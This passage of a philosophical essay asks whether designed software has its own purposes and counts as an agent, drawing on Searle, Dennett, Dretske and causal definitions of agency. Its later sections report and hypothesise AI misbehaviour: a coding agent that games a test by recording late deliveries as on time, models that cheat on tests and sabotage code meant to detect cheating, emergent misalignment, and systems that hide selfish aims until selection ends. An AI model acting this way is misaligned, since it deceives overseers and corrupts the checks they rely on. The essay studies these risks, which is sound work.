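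In a further test, GPT-6 Astra first sketched programs that might use its library, and later had other agents try the library out. Its score rose by 2.3 points, and its libraries shared fewer names with the human ones. Sketching the programs first is a way to plan for how the library will be used, but here the agent did it because the instructions told it to.

### Separating inability from not trying

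To find out whether agents can't look ahead or just don't bother, researchers could give the same first specification with four different instructions:

- The agent should solve this task and nothing more.
- Other requirements will follow, and the agent should make them cheap to add.
- The agent gets a list of the later requirements, but should build only the first.
- The program will be deleted after this task.

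A different agent, which hasn't seen the instructions, would then add the later requirements to each program, including those marked for deletion. It could learn what the first agent foresaw only from the code. The researchers would measure the resources used in both steps and the number of tests passed.

If agents can look ahead but normally don't try, the second instruction should reduce the later work more than the first does. If it makes no difference but the full list helps, the agents can prepare for known requirements but can't guess unknown ones. If even the list doesn't help, the agents have trouble with design itself. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* reports a hint of this last problem. When a task added more rules about how to structure the code, the share of tests that agents passed fell by an average of 27 percentage points. The instruction about deletion shows whether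 agents prepare for later work out of habit. An agent that weighs effort against benefit should stop preparing, while one that has only learned that tidy programs contain tables and interfaces will write them anyway.

The first specification should also contain a hint, like the list of languages in the search tool. One version of the hint would suggest that more languages will be needed, and another that more kinds of search will be. In half the cases, the later requirement should differ from the one the hint suggested. Otherwise an agent that makes everything as general as possible would get credit for foresight without having predicted anything. The tasks would have to be new, because the search tool resembles an existing program, ast-grep, that probably appears in models' training data.

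## Whether a designed system can have purposes of its own

A coding agent might write a table of programming languages because it expects the user to ask for Go and Rust later. The table then has a purpose, but that purpose may be the user's rather than the agent's. A corkscrew's purpose is derived, meaning that it is for opening bottles only because people make it or use it for that. An original purpose doesn't come from a maker or user. People seem to have original purposes, since someone who wants a drink doesn't want it on behalf of a maker or user.

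If software can have only derived purposes, it works for other people however far ahead it looks. The argument for this has three steps:

1. A made thing's purposes come entirely from the people who make it or use it.
2. Whatever it does for those purposes, it does as their instrument.
3. Its acts therefore extend their agency, and it is not an agent itself.

In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) describes a view on which whatever a rover does on Mars is something the roboticist does from a distance, because the rover's design ties it to the roboticist's intentions.

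### Reasons for thinking that programs only borrow

Philosophers usually discuss this in terms of intentionality, a technical word for being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a wish for a drink is about a drink. Something with no intentionality of its own can't want anything.

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in. He follows them so well that people outside take his answers for a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand the symbols either. Any meaning the symbols seem to have, in his view, comes from the computer's programmers and users. He thought people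 say an automatic door knows when to open because tools are "extensions of our purposes".

Some computer scientists replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The man would then contain the whole system and still not know which symbol meant "hamburger".

John Searle argued that running a program is never enough to produce intentionality, and his argument doesn't depend on the computer having a designer. He thought that brains produce intentionality through their physical powers, much as mammary glands produce milk, and that a machine with the same powers could think. A manufactured brain with those powers could therefore have purposes of its own, even if engineers had planned every cell.

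The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that whether a system has purposes of its own depends on how it came to work as it does. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door because people gave it that function, and if they had had other purposes, they could have given it a different one. Dretske looked for functions that nobody assigns, and thought that learning creates them. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) quotes a letter in which he said that people could in principle build a machine that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start.

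Dretske also claimed that people respond to what symbols mean, while machines respond only to the symbols. Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, objects that a symbol's meaning has no effect of its own on behaviour, even in people. If so, responding to meaning can't be what separates people from machines.

Lynne Rudder Baker's argument, from 1981, is about action rather than meaning. In Berkich's reconstruction, its main steps are:

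1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming an intention means thinking something like "I shall do this", which requires a first-person point of view.
3. A machine only transforms information by rules, and no amount of information about a thing from the outside produces a first-person point of view.
4. Machines therefore can't be agents.

Berkich thinks the second step is too demanding even for people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger" would lose seconds he needs to escape. On an account Berkich takes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, it is enough that the caveman wants to escape, believes he can do so by climbing, and climbs because of that desire and belief. Baker herself later allowed that animals and infants have a simpler point of view, and with it a minimal kind of agency.

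He also rejects the third step's assumption that every programmed machine is like a toy car that follows the notches on a plastic disk. Mission control gave the rovers Spirit and Opportunity their destinations, but the rovers mapped the ground and chose their own routes. Other programs learn, evolve by mutation and selection, or write further programs, and Berkich says that in a real sense such programs have "no programmer". He concedes that the rovers have only the crudest intentions, and that he would need further argument to show that a program can have wants and beliefs at all.

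### A coin detector goes to Panama

Dennett approached the question through a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine's detector enters a certain state and releases a drink. Sometimes a worthless metal disc puts the detector into the same state. People call that a mistake, but only because the owners want quarters. Nothing in the detector makes it a quarter detector rather than a detector of quarters and discs.

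Panama's quarter-balboa coins from 1966 to 1984 have the same size, weight and metal as American quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. If a Panamanian soft-drink company picks the coin detector because it recognises quarter-balboas, the detector now makes a mistake when it accepts an American quarter, although nothing inside it has changed. If someone had shipped the detector to Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa would have meant nothing until somebody noticed that the detector was useful there.

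Jerry Fodor thought that words get their meaning from thoughts, but that thoughts have meaning of their own. He dismissed this kind of example as irrelevant because such artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett agreed that the detector's intentionality is derived, but thought that people's is too. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), a later reply to critics, he explained that he had chosen such a simple device so that nobody would argue about it. Anyone who thinks people are different then has to say which feature of people makes the difference.

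### The robot and the sleeper

In Dennett's other thought experiment, someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can survive only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. A capsule fixed in one place might be in the way of a future motorway, so the person builds a giant robot to carry it. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and decide when to cooperate with robots carrying other sleepers. Its owner will be unconscious, so it must make its own plans, some of which may take a century. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission.

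Anyone who thinks artefacts have only borrowed purposes must say that this robot never really decides anything. But Dennett points out that people are in much the same position. Dawkins described organisms as survival machines for their genes, which can't act quickly or intelligently for themselves. The resulting dilemma can be put in six steps:

1. If a design process builds something to serve an end, the thing's purposes derive from that process.
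2. Natural selection is a design process, and it built human brains because they helped to copy genes.
3. People's purposes therefore derive from natural selection.
4. Either derived purposes can also be a thing's own, or they can't.
5. If they can't, people have no purposes of their own.
6. If they can, the robot's having a designer doesn't show that it has no purposes of its own.

Few people will accept the conclusion in step 5, and Dennett doesn't. He thinks human purposes are real as well as derived. The argument only removes one reason for denying that the robot has purposes. The robot could still lack them for another reason, such as not having the physical powers that Searle thought necessary.

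Accepting step 6 has a consequence that Fodor and Dretske found unacceptable. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet, its eye may have wrongly signalled a fly, or correctly signalled a small dark moving thing. Which is right depends on what the signal is for, and natural selection provides no written specification to check. Dennett concludes that where two interpretations fit equally well, no further fact settles which is right, and that this applies to human thoughts too.

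Dretske could avoid the dilemma by rejecting step 1, because he thought that purposes come from learning, whatever process built the learner. On this view, even the robot might acquire purposes in its first years of service. Fodor objected that learning has no definite end, so there is no definite point at which a learned state has its meaning and can start to be wrong. Dennett adds that if trial and error in one lifetime can give a state a function, trial and error over a species' history should do so too. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned anything, and this behavior plainly has a purpose. Dretske accepted that, on his view, no one is born with beliefs or concepts.

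### Whether natural selection has anything to lend

A corkscrew gets its purpose from people who wanted to open bottles. Natural selection has no wants, so it seems unable to give anything a purpose in this way, and step 3 fails.

Dennett grants that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he argues that it still favours designs for particular reasons. It kept hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make. He also thinks that purposes can't all be borrowed from earlier purposes in somebody's mind, because the chain would go back forever, so it has to start with a process that produces purposes without representing any.

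In 1993 Dennett asked whether an engineer and natural selection differ in more than degree. They do, because even a dull engineer can reject a bridge on paper if it would fall down, while selection can't reject a design that hasn't been built. Some engineers do adopt the first thing that occurs to them, but that affects how reliably they find good designs, which is a matter of degree.

Several philosophers of biology warn against treating selection as an agent. *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) defines such thinking as modelling something as if it made choices to achieve a goal. Samir Okasha accepts it for organisms whose parts work towards a single end, but would drop it for natural selection because it suggests that selection steers towards ever better designs. Peter Godfrey-Smith calls the habit a trap that is hard to escape. Veit cites a 1944 experiment in which people attributed intentions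 to two triangles and a circle moving around a screen. Dennett replied to Godfrey-Smith that his book gave no examples of biologists misled by this way of thinking.

However, the dilemma may not need an agent. According to Veit, most philosophers of biology now accept that a trait can have a purpose because selection kept it for its effects. In this sense, hearts are for pumping blood, even if selection doesn't want anything. The sun, by contrast, warms the planets but isn't for warming them.

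This preserves the idea that selection produces purposes, but it changes the conclusion. If selection produces purposes without having any itself, then people's purposes aren't borrowed the way a corkscrew's are, and the parallel with the robot fails. But if a blind process can give animals purposes of their own, it might do the same for other software.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, raises a different objection to the parallel. A programmer's design explains what a computer is for, so Dennett needs natural selection to explain what minds are for in the same way. Elliott Sober doubts that selection explains any individual's traits. Suppose an animal with a useful new mutation has two young. One lacks the mutation and dies, while the other inherits it and passes it on to a daughter. The daughter has the trait because of mutation and inheritance,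 not because her uncle died. Karen Neander replies that selection helps explain traits when changes accumulate over generations. The simulated insects that evolved connections between their genes seem to support her, because selection changed which bodies later mutations could produce.

Even if Neander is right, Nanay argues, selection explains less than a programmer does. Engineers designed a type of corkscrew to open bottles, so any corkscrew of that type is for opening bottles. Selection favoured my ancestors' hearts for pumping, which tells us what my heart is for only if mine belongs to the same type as theirs. There are three obvious ways to decide whether it does:

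- Function won't do, because function is what we were trying to explain.
- Shape won't do either, since fish and human hearts differ, and a badly deformed heart is still a heart.
- Common descent puts too much together. An eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg descend from the same limb, but a wing is not a leg.

Counting only recent ancestors would separate wings from legs. But eagles' eyes and ancient amphibians' eyes belong together, so "recent" has to cover a much longer period for eyes than for limbs. Nanay thinks the only way to say how long is to ask what selection favoured each organ for, which reintroduces function. He concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense that ours isn't, but adds that this doesn't show that computers can't think.

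Dennett's defenders could start with one particular heart, trace its line of descent, and ask which effect kept that line going over the last few thousand generations. This avoids the circularity of deciding beforehand which organs count as hearts. It leaves the number of generations to include vague, but that is a smaller problem.

Nanay's contrast works for a program that someone wrote to a plan, but it also fits some software badly. After eighty generations of edits by coding agents, code that began as a file viewer may have become something else, and no single plan determines its type. Deciding what the code is for then raises the same difficulty as deciding what the eagle's wing is for.

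### When a program does the designing

Suppose a delivery firm uses software to plan its van routes, and the plan always keeps one van in the depot until three o'clock. If no van were held back, orders that arrive after lunch would go out late. The firm had other software design the planner, and that software could have arrived at the rule about the van in several ways.

The designing software might have searched blindly, making random changes to a planner and keeping the versions that delivered the most parcels on time. In that case, neither a person nor the software would have thought of holding back a van. If purposes depend on what a maker had in mind, the rule for holding back a van has none, or at most a share in the firm's general wish for punctual deliveries. If purposes depend on selection, the rule's purpose is to catch late orders, because that is why versions with the rule survived.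 Berkich is right that nobody programmed the rule, but the firm chose the test, so the planner as a whole still has a purpose borrowed from the firm.

A coding agent with foresight might instead have read the firm's records, worked out that a spare van would handle the afternoon orders, and written the rule before any van left the depot. The rule's purpose then seems more thoroughly borrowed, because its designer had this very detail in mind. But the rule can borrow a purpose from the coding agent only if the agent has one. If Searle is right, the agent has none, and the rule gets its purpose from the people at the firm, perhaps only when they notice the spare van and come to rely on it, as the soft-drink company did with the coin detector.

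On Dretske's view, the agent's foresight makes no difference to whether the planner it designs can have purposes of its own. A designer's expectations can give the planner only assigned functions. If the finished planner learns from its own deliveries that Fridays are busy, the state that comes to represent a busy Friday could have a function that nobody assigned. The same could happen if blind search had produced the planner.

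The designing software might also have an aim its makers never set. Suppose a coding agent was rewarded in training for passing tests and came to pursue this for its own sake. The test for the planner counts the parcels it records as delivered on time, so the agent writes a planner that records every parcel as on time, including the late ones. These false records serve none of the firm's purposes. If they have a purpose, it comes from the coding agent, and in that case not all purposes of made things come from people.

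One answer is that the false records are just a fault. A corkscrew that crumbles corks isn't trying to crumble them. The agent would seem more likely to have an aim if it found other ways to pass when the firm changed the test. That aim could be said to come from the engineers, because they designed the training, but they never wanted the agent to have it. Natural selection likewise produced people who use contraception, and hardly anyone would say they are carrying out their genes' purposes when they use it.

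The table compares how the main views treat the designing software's foresight.

| View | What gives a thing its purposes | Does its designer's foresight matter? |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's-purpose argument | What makers and users intend | Yes, it makes more of the details borrowed |
| Searle | Physical powers like those of a brain | No |
| Dretske | Learning after it was made | No |
| Selected effects | The effects for which earlier versions survived | No, unless it affects which versions survive |
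| Dennett | Its role in a larger scheme of purposes | Only as a clue |

Dennett treats foresight as only a clue to a thing's function, because designs don't always turn out as intended. Someone who sets out to make a pocket watch may produce a useless watch that is an excellent paperweight. He thinks what a thing does well is usually a better guide to its function than what its maker said.

### A person planned in advance

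In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a designer with perfect foresight. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Everything in her universe follows from earlier conditions and the laws of nature, and she knows both. She works out which fertilised egg would grow into a man who would bring the event about, and creates that egg in a woman called Mary. The man, Ernie, grows up mentally healthy and self-controlled. Thirty years later, after thinking it over, he decides for his own reasons that the act Diana planned is best, and does it.

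Mele built an argument about free will on this case, which Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, quotes:

1. Because of how Diana produced him, Ernie is not a free agent and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, there is no significant difference between Ernie's origin and that of any normal person in a universe where earlier events determine everything.
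3. So nobody in such a universe is free or responsible.

Mele has no settled view on the first premise. Fischer rejects it, starting from a more ordinary story in which Mary and her partner John use contraception, it fails, and they have Ernie. Nobody would think that Ernie's responsibility at thirty depends on whether his parents wanted a child. It wouldn't seem to matter even if they had hoped he would perform this particular act. Diana differs from such parents only in how much she plans.

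Fischer then imagines a clinic where a random number decides which of two women will receive a fertilised egg, and a robot with no goals for the child, Ernie, implants it in Mary. If Diana secretly took the robot's place and everything else stayed the same, Fischer can't see how Ernie would be less responsible. Someone who starts with Diana's case may still conclude that ordinary cases are equally troubling. Fischer regards this as a stalemate in which neither starting point has a better claim.

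Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, distinguishes four ways of reading the argument and finds that none threatens the view that people can be free in a deterministic universe. Mickelson suggests a different explanation for Ernie's lack of freedom, that he didn't create himself, which would apply to everyone whether or not someone designed them.

Being designed seems easier to reconcile with having purposes than with being free. Even someone who thinks Ernie isn't free will probably agree that he wants things and acts for reasons, so a purpose can be his own even though Diana intended him to have it. If he has purposes despite her perfect foresight, a program is very unlikely to lack them just because a coding agent had some patchy foresight of what it would do. But Ernie has a human brain, and hardly anyone doubts that such a brain can have purposes. His case shows at most that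 planning doesn't remove purposes from something that would otherwise have them, which leaves open whether a program would have any to begin with.

Ernie has also had thirty years of growing up. Mele has written about "instant agents", imaginary beings with no such history, and about whether a being needs a history to be morally responsible. A newly written program is more like an instant agent than like Ernie. Dretske could therefore say that Ernie has purposes of his own and that the program, on its first day, has none.

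### Breeders and wild populations

Foresight can also enter a design process through the choice of what to keep, even if the variation is blind. Farmers have bred animals this way for thousands of years. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development resembles this kind of breeding more than it resembles evolution in the wild.

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will make advanced AI systems selfish and eager for power. He reasoned that evolution needs only variants that differ in success and pass on their traits, and that AI systems meet those conditions. Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet them too. Breeders who wanted gentle, obedient dogs didn't let aggressive ones reproduce, and the result was the opposite of what Hendrycks fears. The traits that evolve therefore depend on who does the selecting and what they want.

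A population is domesticated, in their sense, as long as people control its reproduction. That doesn't make it safe, since people have bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Breeders can also get unwanted results. Potato breeders have sometimes produced poisonous plants by accident, and AI developers also work with systems they only partly understand. In their view, this doesn't make the selection blind.

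By this standard, the Darwin Gödel Machine breeds domesticated programs. A language model proposes the variants, but people chose the benchmark and the rule for picking parents. ELITE is less clear, because the language model also chooses which changes to combine, and people supply only the checks that the result must pass. People still decide whether to run the system and what to do with the programs it produces.

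Foresighted selection can give a creature purposes borrowed from people without removing the ones it already has. A spaniel has floppy ears because breeders liked them, so the ears have a borrowed purpose, but the spaniel's desire for food is its own. The spaniel inherited that desire from wolves, however, and wolves got it from blind selection. A coding agent has no wild ancestors, so if it has purposes of its own, they must have come from somewhere else, such as its training.

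An AI system with hidden selfish aims might behave well while people were choosing which systems to keep, then pursue those aims afterwards. Boudry and Friederich accept that such a system would try to undermine its own domestication. They point out that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain, unless each generation became slightly more selfish without its designers noticing. They have seen no convincing reason to expect such a gradual change.

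They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral", that is, copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money. Blind selection could then favour programs that look after themselves, as it did with animals. On the selected-effects view, those programs would have purposes that no person gave them.

An AI system that escaped human control need not be shaped by blind selection, because it could improve itself, using its own foresight to decide which of its traits to keep. Earlier versions of the system would then design later ones with foresight. If someone takes up running because of a decision they made last year, we regard the purpose as their own. The same might be true of a self-improving system's purposes, although its first version would still have started with aims that came from people or from the training they designed.

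## When designed software counts as an agent, and what follows

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) uses the heart to show that agency takes more than a function. A heart has a purpose and can serve it well or badly, but nobody thinks it is an agent. A program could therefore have purposes of its own, rather than its makers', and still not be an agent. The main accounts of agency differ on what else it would need, and only some require foresight.

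Part of the disagreement is about what the word "agent" is for. According to Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, AI researchers often call a system an agent without implying that it has a point of view or that anyone could blame it for what it does.

### When it helps to talk about goals

Dennett asks only whether we can predict something well by treating it as having beliefs and desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) quotes his definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". To predict a chess program's next move, for example, it helps to suppose that the program wants to win the queen and sees that a knight is guarding her. Working through its code would take far longer. The program needn't really look ahead to pass this test, as long as it behaves as if it did.

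The word "usefully" matters because people can describe almost anything as pursuing a goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give the examples of a rock whose goal is to roll downhill and a broken thermostat whose goal is 20 degrees, the only setting it ever produces. Valuing all outcomes equally is a goal that fits every possible behaviour. An observer needs some principle for deciding which goals count, and Abel and colleagues argue that the choice is arbitrary. The observer also has to choose the system's boundary. A stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. With a coding agent, one observer might include only the language model, and another might include the model and its scaffold.

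*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. But an answer can depend on the chosen frame without being subjective. Whether a train passenger is moving depends on whether we measure from the seat or the track, and each measurement has a correct result. Dung similarly holds in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that the patterns that make such predictions succeed really exist in the behaviour. List suggests treating successful prediction as evidence of agency. A driving licence is similarly evidence that someone can drive, but it doesn't give them that ability.

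### If actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does in response to what it observes. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a valve would, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

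In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. If it goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30. When someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the two chances change places, and a mouse that knows this will go left. It would also change sides if the ice became so slippery that it usually slid the wrong way.

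The same method can show what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenters change the setup so that the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese will stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese.

This test requires something like the third mark of foresight, a choice that changes appropriately with the conditions, but not the other two. The mouse has to know about the change, but it can find out by trying both sides many times, so a system can pass by trial and error without predicting anything.

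Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether we include the adaptation that happens during its design. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The existing thermostat will still switch the machine on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a thermostat that switches it on when the room is warm, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes the test. Kenton and colleagues treat software from reinforcement learning (training by reward) in the same way. The policy generally won't adapt once it is fixed after training, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

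If the creation process always counted, a clam's hinge would be part of an agent too, since a different sea would have led to a different hinge. In the comments on *Discovering agents*, an online post about the paper, one of the paper's authors says the spinal reflex likewise reflects "an agentic decision by evolution". The author suggests calling something a "proper agent" if it can adapt by itself. People are proper agents by this definition because they can cope with a new environment without evolving again, while an ant probably isn't quite one. Another commenter objects that nobody can run the test on a physical system without first deciding what counts as its policy, and that there may be no right answer for a reflex or an ant. The author accepts that the formal method depends on how one divides up the variables, and thinks its main value is making arguments about agency precise.

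A system that adapts to enough different changes may need something like foresight. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that any system that makes good decisions across a wide enough range of changed conditions must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. Their proof recovers the model from the system's choices. Suppose a courier can cross a river by bridge or ferry, and must choose before finding out whether the bridge is open. The bridge route takes 20 minutes when the bridge is open and 80 when it is shut. If the courier switches to the ferry once the bridge is shut on more than one day in three, the courier must expect the ferry to take about 40 minutes, because 2/3 × 20 + 1/3 × 80 = 40. Enough choices like this reveal everything about the routes that matters to the decision. They don't reveal how the courier stores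 that information, because a very long list of memorised answers would produce the same choices.

### Learning what leads to what

Butlin accepts Dretske's view that an agent must have learned to do what it does, but thinks this condition alone would count too many systems as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets it because it learned to label pictures of pandas on the basis of internal states that correlated with pandas. Yet AlexNet isn't trying to achieve anything, and its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

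Butlin adds that an agent must have learned to do some things because of what they make possible later. Reinforcement learning can produce this kind of behaviour. Suppose that in a video game, picking up a key earns nothing and using it to open a door earns 10 points. One common method keeps an estimate of what each move is worth, and corrects it after the move according to the error

reward + 0.9 × (estimate for the best next move) − (current estimate)

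The 0.9 makes later rewards count slightly less. All the estimates start at 0. Suppose each correction adds half the error to the estimate. The first time the program opens the door, the error is 10, so the estimate for opening it rises to 5. The next time the program picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25. That estimate is now positive because picking up the key leads to opening the door, although picking up the key has never earned a point.

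Even this doesn't require foresight in the full sense. The program has stored a number for the move but doesn't represent the door the move leads to, much like the thief who dials 1207 out of habit. Dung calls this habitual control and distinguishes it from goal-directed control, in which a system represents how good the outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and uses this to choose what to do.

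Psychologists can distinguish habitual from goal-directed control by making an outcome worthless and seeing whether the animal still works for it. In experiments published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, made them ill after they ate it. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less, although pressing had never been followed by illness. Rats that had stored only how rewarding pressing had been would have kept pressing as before.

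For Dung, goal-directedness is one of five dimensions of agency. The others are autonomy, efficacy, planning, and acting for reasons. Autonomy means starting activity unprompted and relying on what one has learned rather than on what a designer built in, and efficacy means affecting the world without a go-between. He suggests that planning isn't enough for acting for reasons, because a system also needs beliefs and the ability to reflect on its reasons and reject them. A system can rank high on one dimension and low on another. People with locked-in syndrome, for instance, lack only efficacy. *Agency in humans and AI* (2026) also recommends thinking in several dimensions instead of looking for one definition.

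List requires an agent to have beliefs and desires, meaning representations of how things are and how they should be, that guide what it does. A critic might say that language models have no stable beliefs, since their answers can change when the same question is reworded. List cites a reply by Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that an accurate internal representation of the world could help a model predict text, so training may have produced one. Experiments would be needed to find out whether it did.

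Other accounts include foresight in the definition of agency. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that agency is essentially the ability to model what different actions would lead to. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) starts from the causal definition and adds that an agent must be able to represent how its actions relate to outcomes.

### Keeping oneself going

On biological accounts, goals begin with staying alive. A bacterium swims away from poison, and if it stopped doing such things it would soon die. Its activity can therefore go well or badly for the bacterium itself, whatever any designer or observer wants. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde gave an influential version of this idea in 2009, in which an agent's norms come from its need to maintain itself. As Abel and colleagues summarise it, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions,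 has goals or norms, and regulates its interactions with its surroundings according to them.

By this definition, an agent is something that must act to survive, whether or not it has foresight. A bacterium therefore qualifies, but a program that plans for months doesn't, because its file stays on the disk however badly it performs. *Agency from a causal perspective* observes that language models, unlike navigation systems, express a desire to preserve themselves, but expressing that desire is different from having to act to survive.

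Dung thinks an account of agency shouldn't exclude AI systems in advance, because an account that does can't describe how they differ from one another. A defender of the biological account could answer that it excludes only the machines people have built so far. Dennett's robot, which has to find energy and avoid danger for centuries while its owner sleeps, comes much closer to meeting that account's condition.

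### Four programs

The table applies these criteria to four kinds of software. The scaffold in the last column is the program without a language model inside it.

| Criterion | Sorting routine found by search | Program that searches over programs | Coding agent | Scaffold written by another coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: talk of goals helps prediction | Hardly | A little | Yes | Hardly |
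| Kenton: adapts by itself | No | Yes, by trial and error | Often, if it can read about the change | No |
| Kenton: adapts, counting the process that made it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Butlin: has learned to value steps for what they lead to | No | Only in some designs | Yes, if it learned from rewards for whole tasks | No |
| Dung: profile on five dimensions | Borderline goals at most | Simple goals, hardly any planning | Goals and some planning, limited autonomy, reasons in doubt | No goals of its own |
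| List: beliefs and desires explain what it does | No | Doubtful | Plausibly | No |
| Models the outcomes of its actions | No | Not if it only compares scores | To some extent | No |
| Biological: maintains itself | No | No | No | No |

The sorting routine is a harder case than it looks, because some routines behave a little as if they were pursuing a goal despite interference. They keep swapping neighbouring items until nothing is out of order, so they will still sort the list if someone shuffles it halfway through. But anyone who knows what the routine does can already predict this, and assuming that it wants an ordered list doesn't help them predict anything more.

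A program that searches over programs passes the causal test even if it has no foresight. If someone changed the computer's add instruction to subtract, the candidates would get different scores and the search would end up with a different program. Whether the search meets Butlin's condition depends on how it scores candidates. A search that always keeps the best candidate doesn't take into account what a candidate leads to. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by contrast, credits a program with the successes of its descendants, much as the game-playing program credits the key with the points for the door.

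A coding agent's parameters stay fixed while it works, but it can pass the causal test that other trained policies fail because it can read about changes in the effects of its actions. If its instructions warn that the usual command for saving a file now deletes it, the agent can use another command without retraining. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because people also respond when told that an action has new consequences. The coding agent's autonomy is limited because it normally waits for a request, and the evidence from its forecasts and code that it models outcomes is patchy.

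The answers for the scaffold are much the same as for the sorting routine, even though a coding agent wrote the scaffold and may have planned it carefully. Once the scaffold has a language model inside it, the two together are a coding agent, and the answers in that column apply. List similarly thinks that free will would belong to an AI system as a whole, not to the computer it runs on.

### Why the designer's foresight doesn't settle it

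Suppose a blind search and a far-sighted engineer produce identical programs. The two copies will do the same things in the same circumstances, so any criterion based on what a program does or how it works must apply equally to both. Butlin's criterion also depends on the program's history, but on whether the program learned rather than on its maker's foresight. Dung requires any good account of agency to be neutral about origins, since people are agents and natural selection made them.

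Software can be an agent even if whatever designed it had no foresight. Natural selection produced agents without foresight, and a blind search could in principle find a program that learns from rewards. A designer's foresight is also not enough to make its product an agent. The engineers who designed the thermostat knew exactly what it would do in a cold room, but a thermostat is not an agent.

The causal test doesn't require the designer to have foresight, even when it counts the creation process. That process only has to be one that would have produced something different under different conditions, and evolution and trial and error can both meet this requirement. Foresight matters more in practice, because engineers who can tell which designs lead to agents can decide whether to build one.

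### Aims that training never represented

Engineers can also build an agent whose aims they didn't choose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a search through possible policies for one that earns the most reward, and discusses two ways this can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the reward measures the wrong thing, as with the delivery planner that recorded late parcels as on time. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right, but the system learns to pursue something else that coincided with the reward during training.

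Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated misgeneralization with a video game. During training, their program earned a reward for reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin after training, the program often ran past it to the end. The program had learned to run to the right, although the training process checked only whether it reached the coin and nothing in that process represented running to the right as an aim.

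In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered what would happen if training produced a mesa-optimizer, a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Training selects systems for their results, so the system's own goal only has to produce good results during training. They imagined a cleaning robot that learns to value sweeping dusty floors instead of having clean ones. Both goals lead to the same behaviour until the robot gets the chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. A system with foresight can find new ways to pursue a mistaken goal, while a program that has only learned to run to the right can do little with one.

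This was largely a theoretical argument in 2019. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples explained that the unsafe code was for a computer security class. The code was just as unsafe, so the model had apparently learned something from the intention that the examples implied.

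In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect from training with rewards. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program before its tests could fail, and then trained it on real tasks where these tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage code meant to detect cheating, in about 12% of attempts, although training had never rewarded sabotage. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared.

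These experiments show that training can produce tendencies that nobody rewarded. They are weaker evidence that a model has a lasting aim, because such a model should also find new ways to pursue its aim when the old ones stop working.

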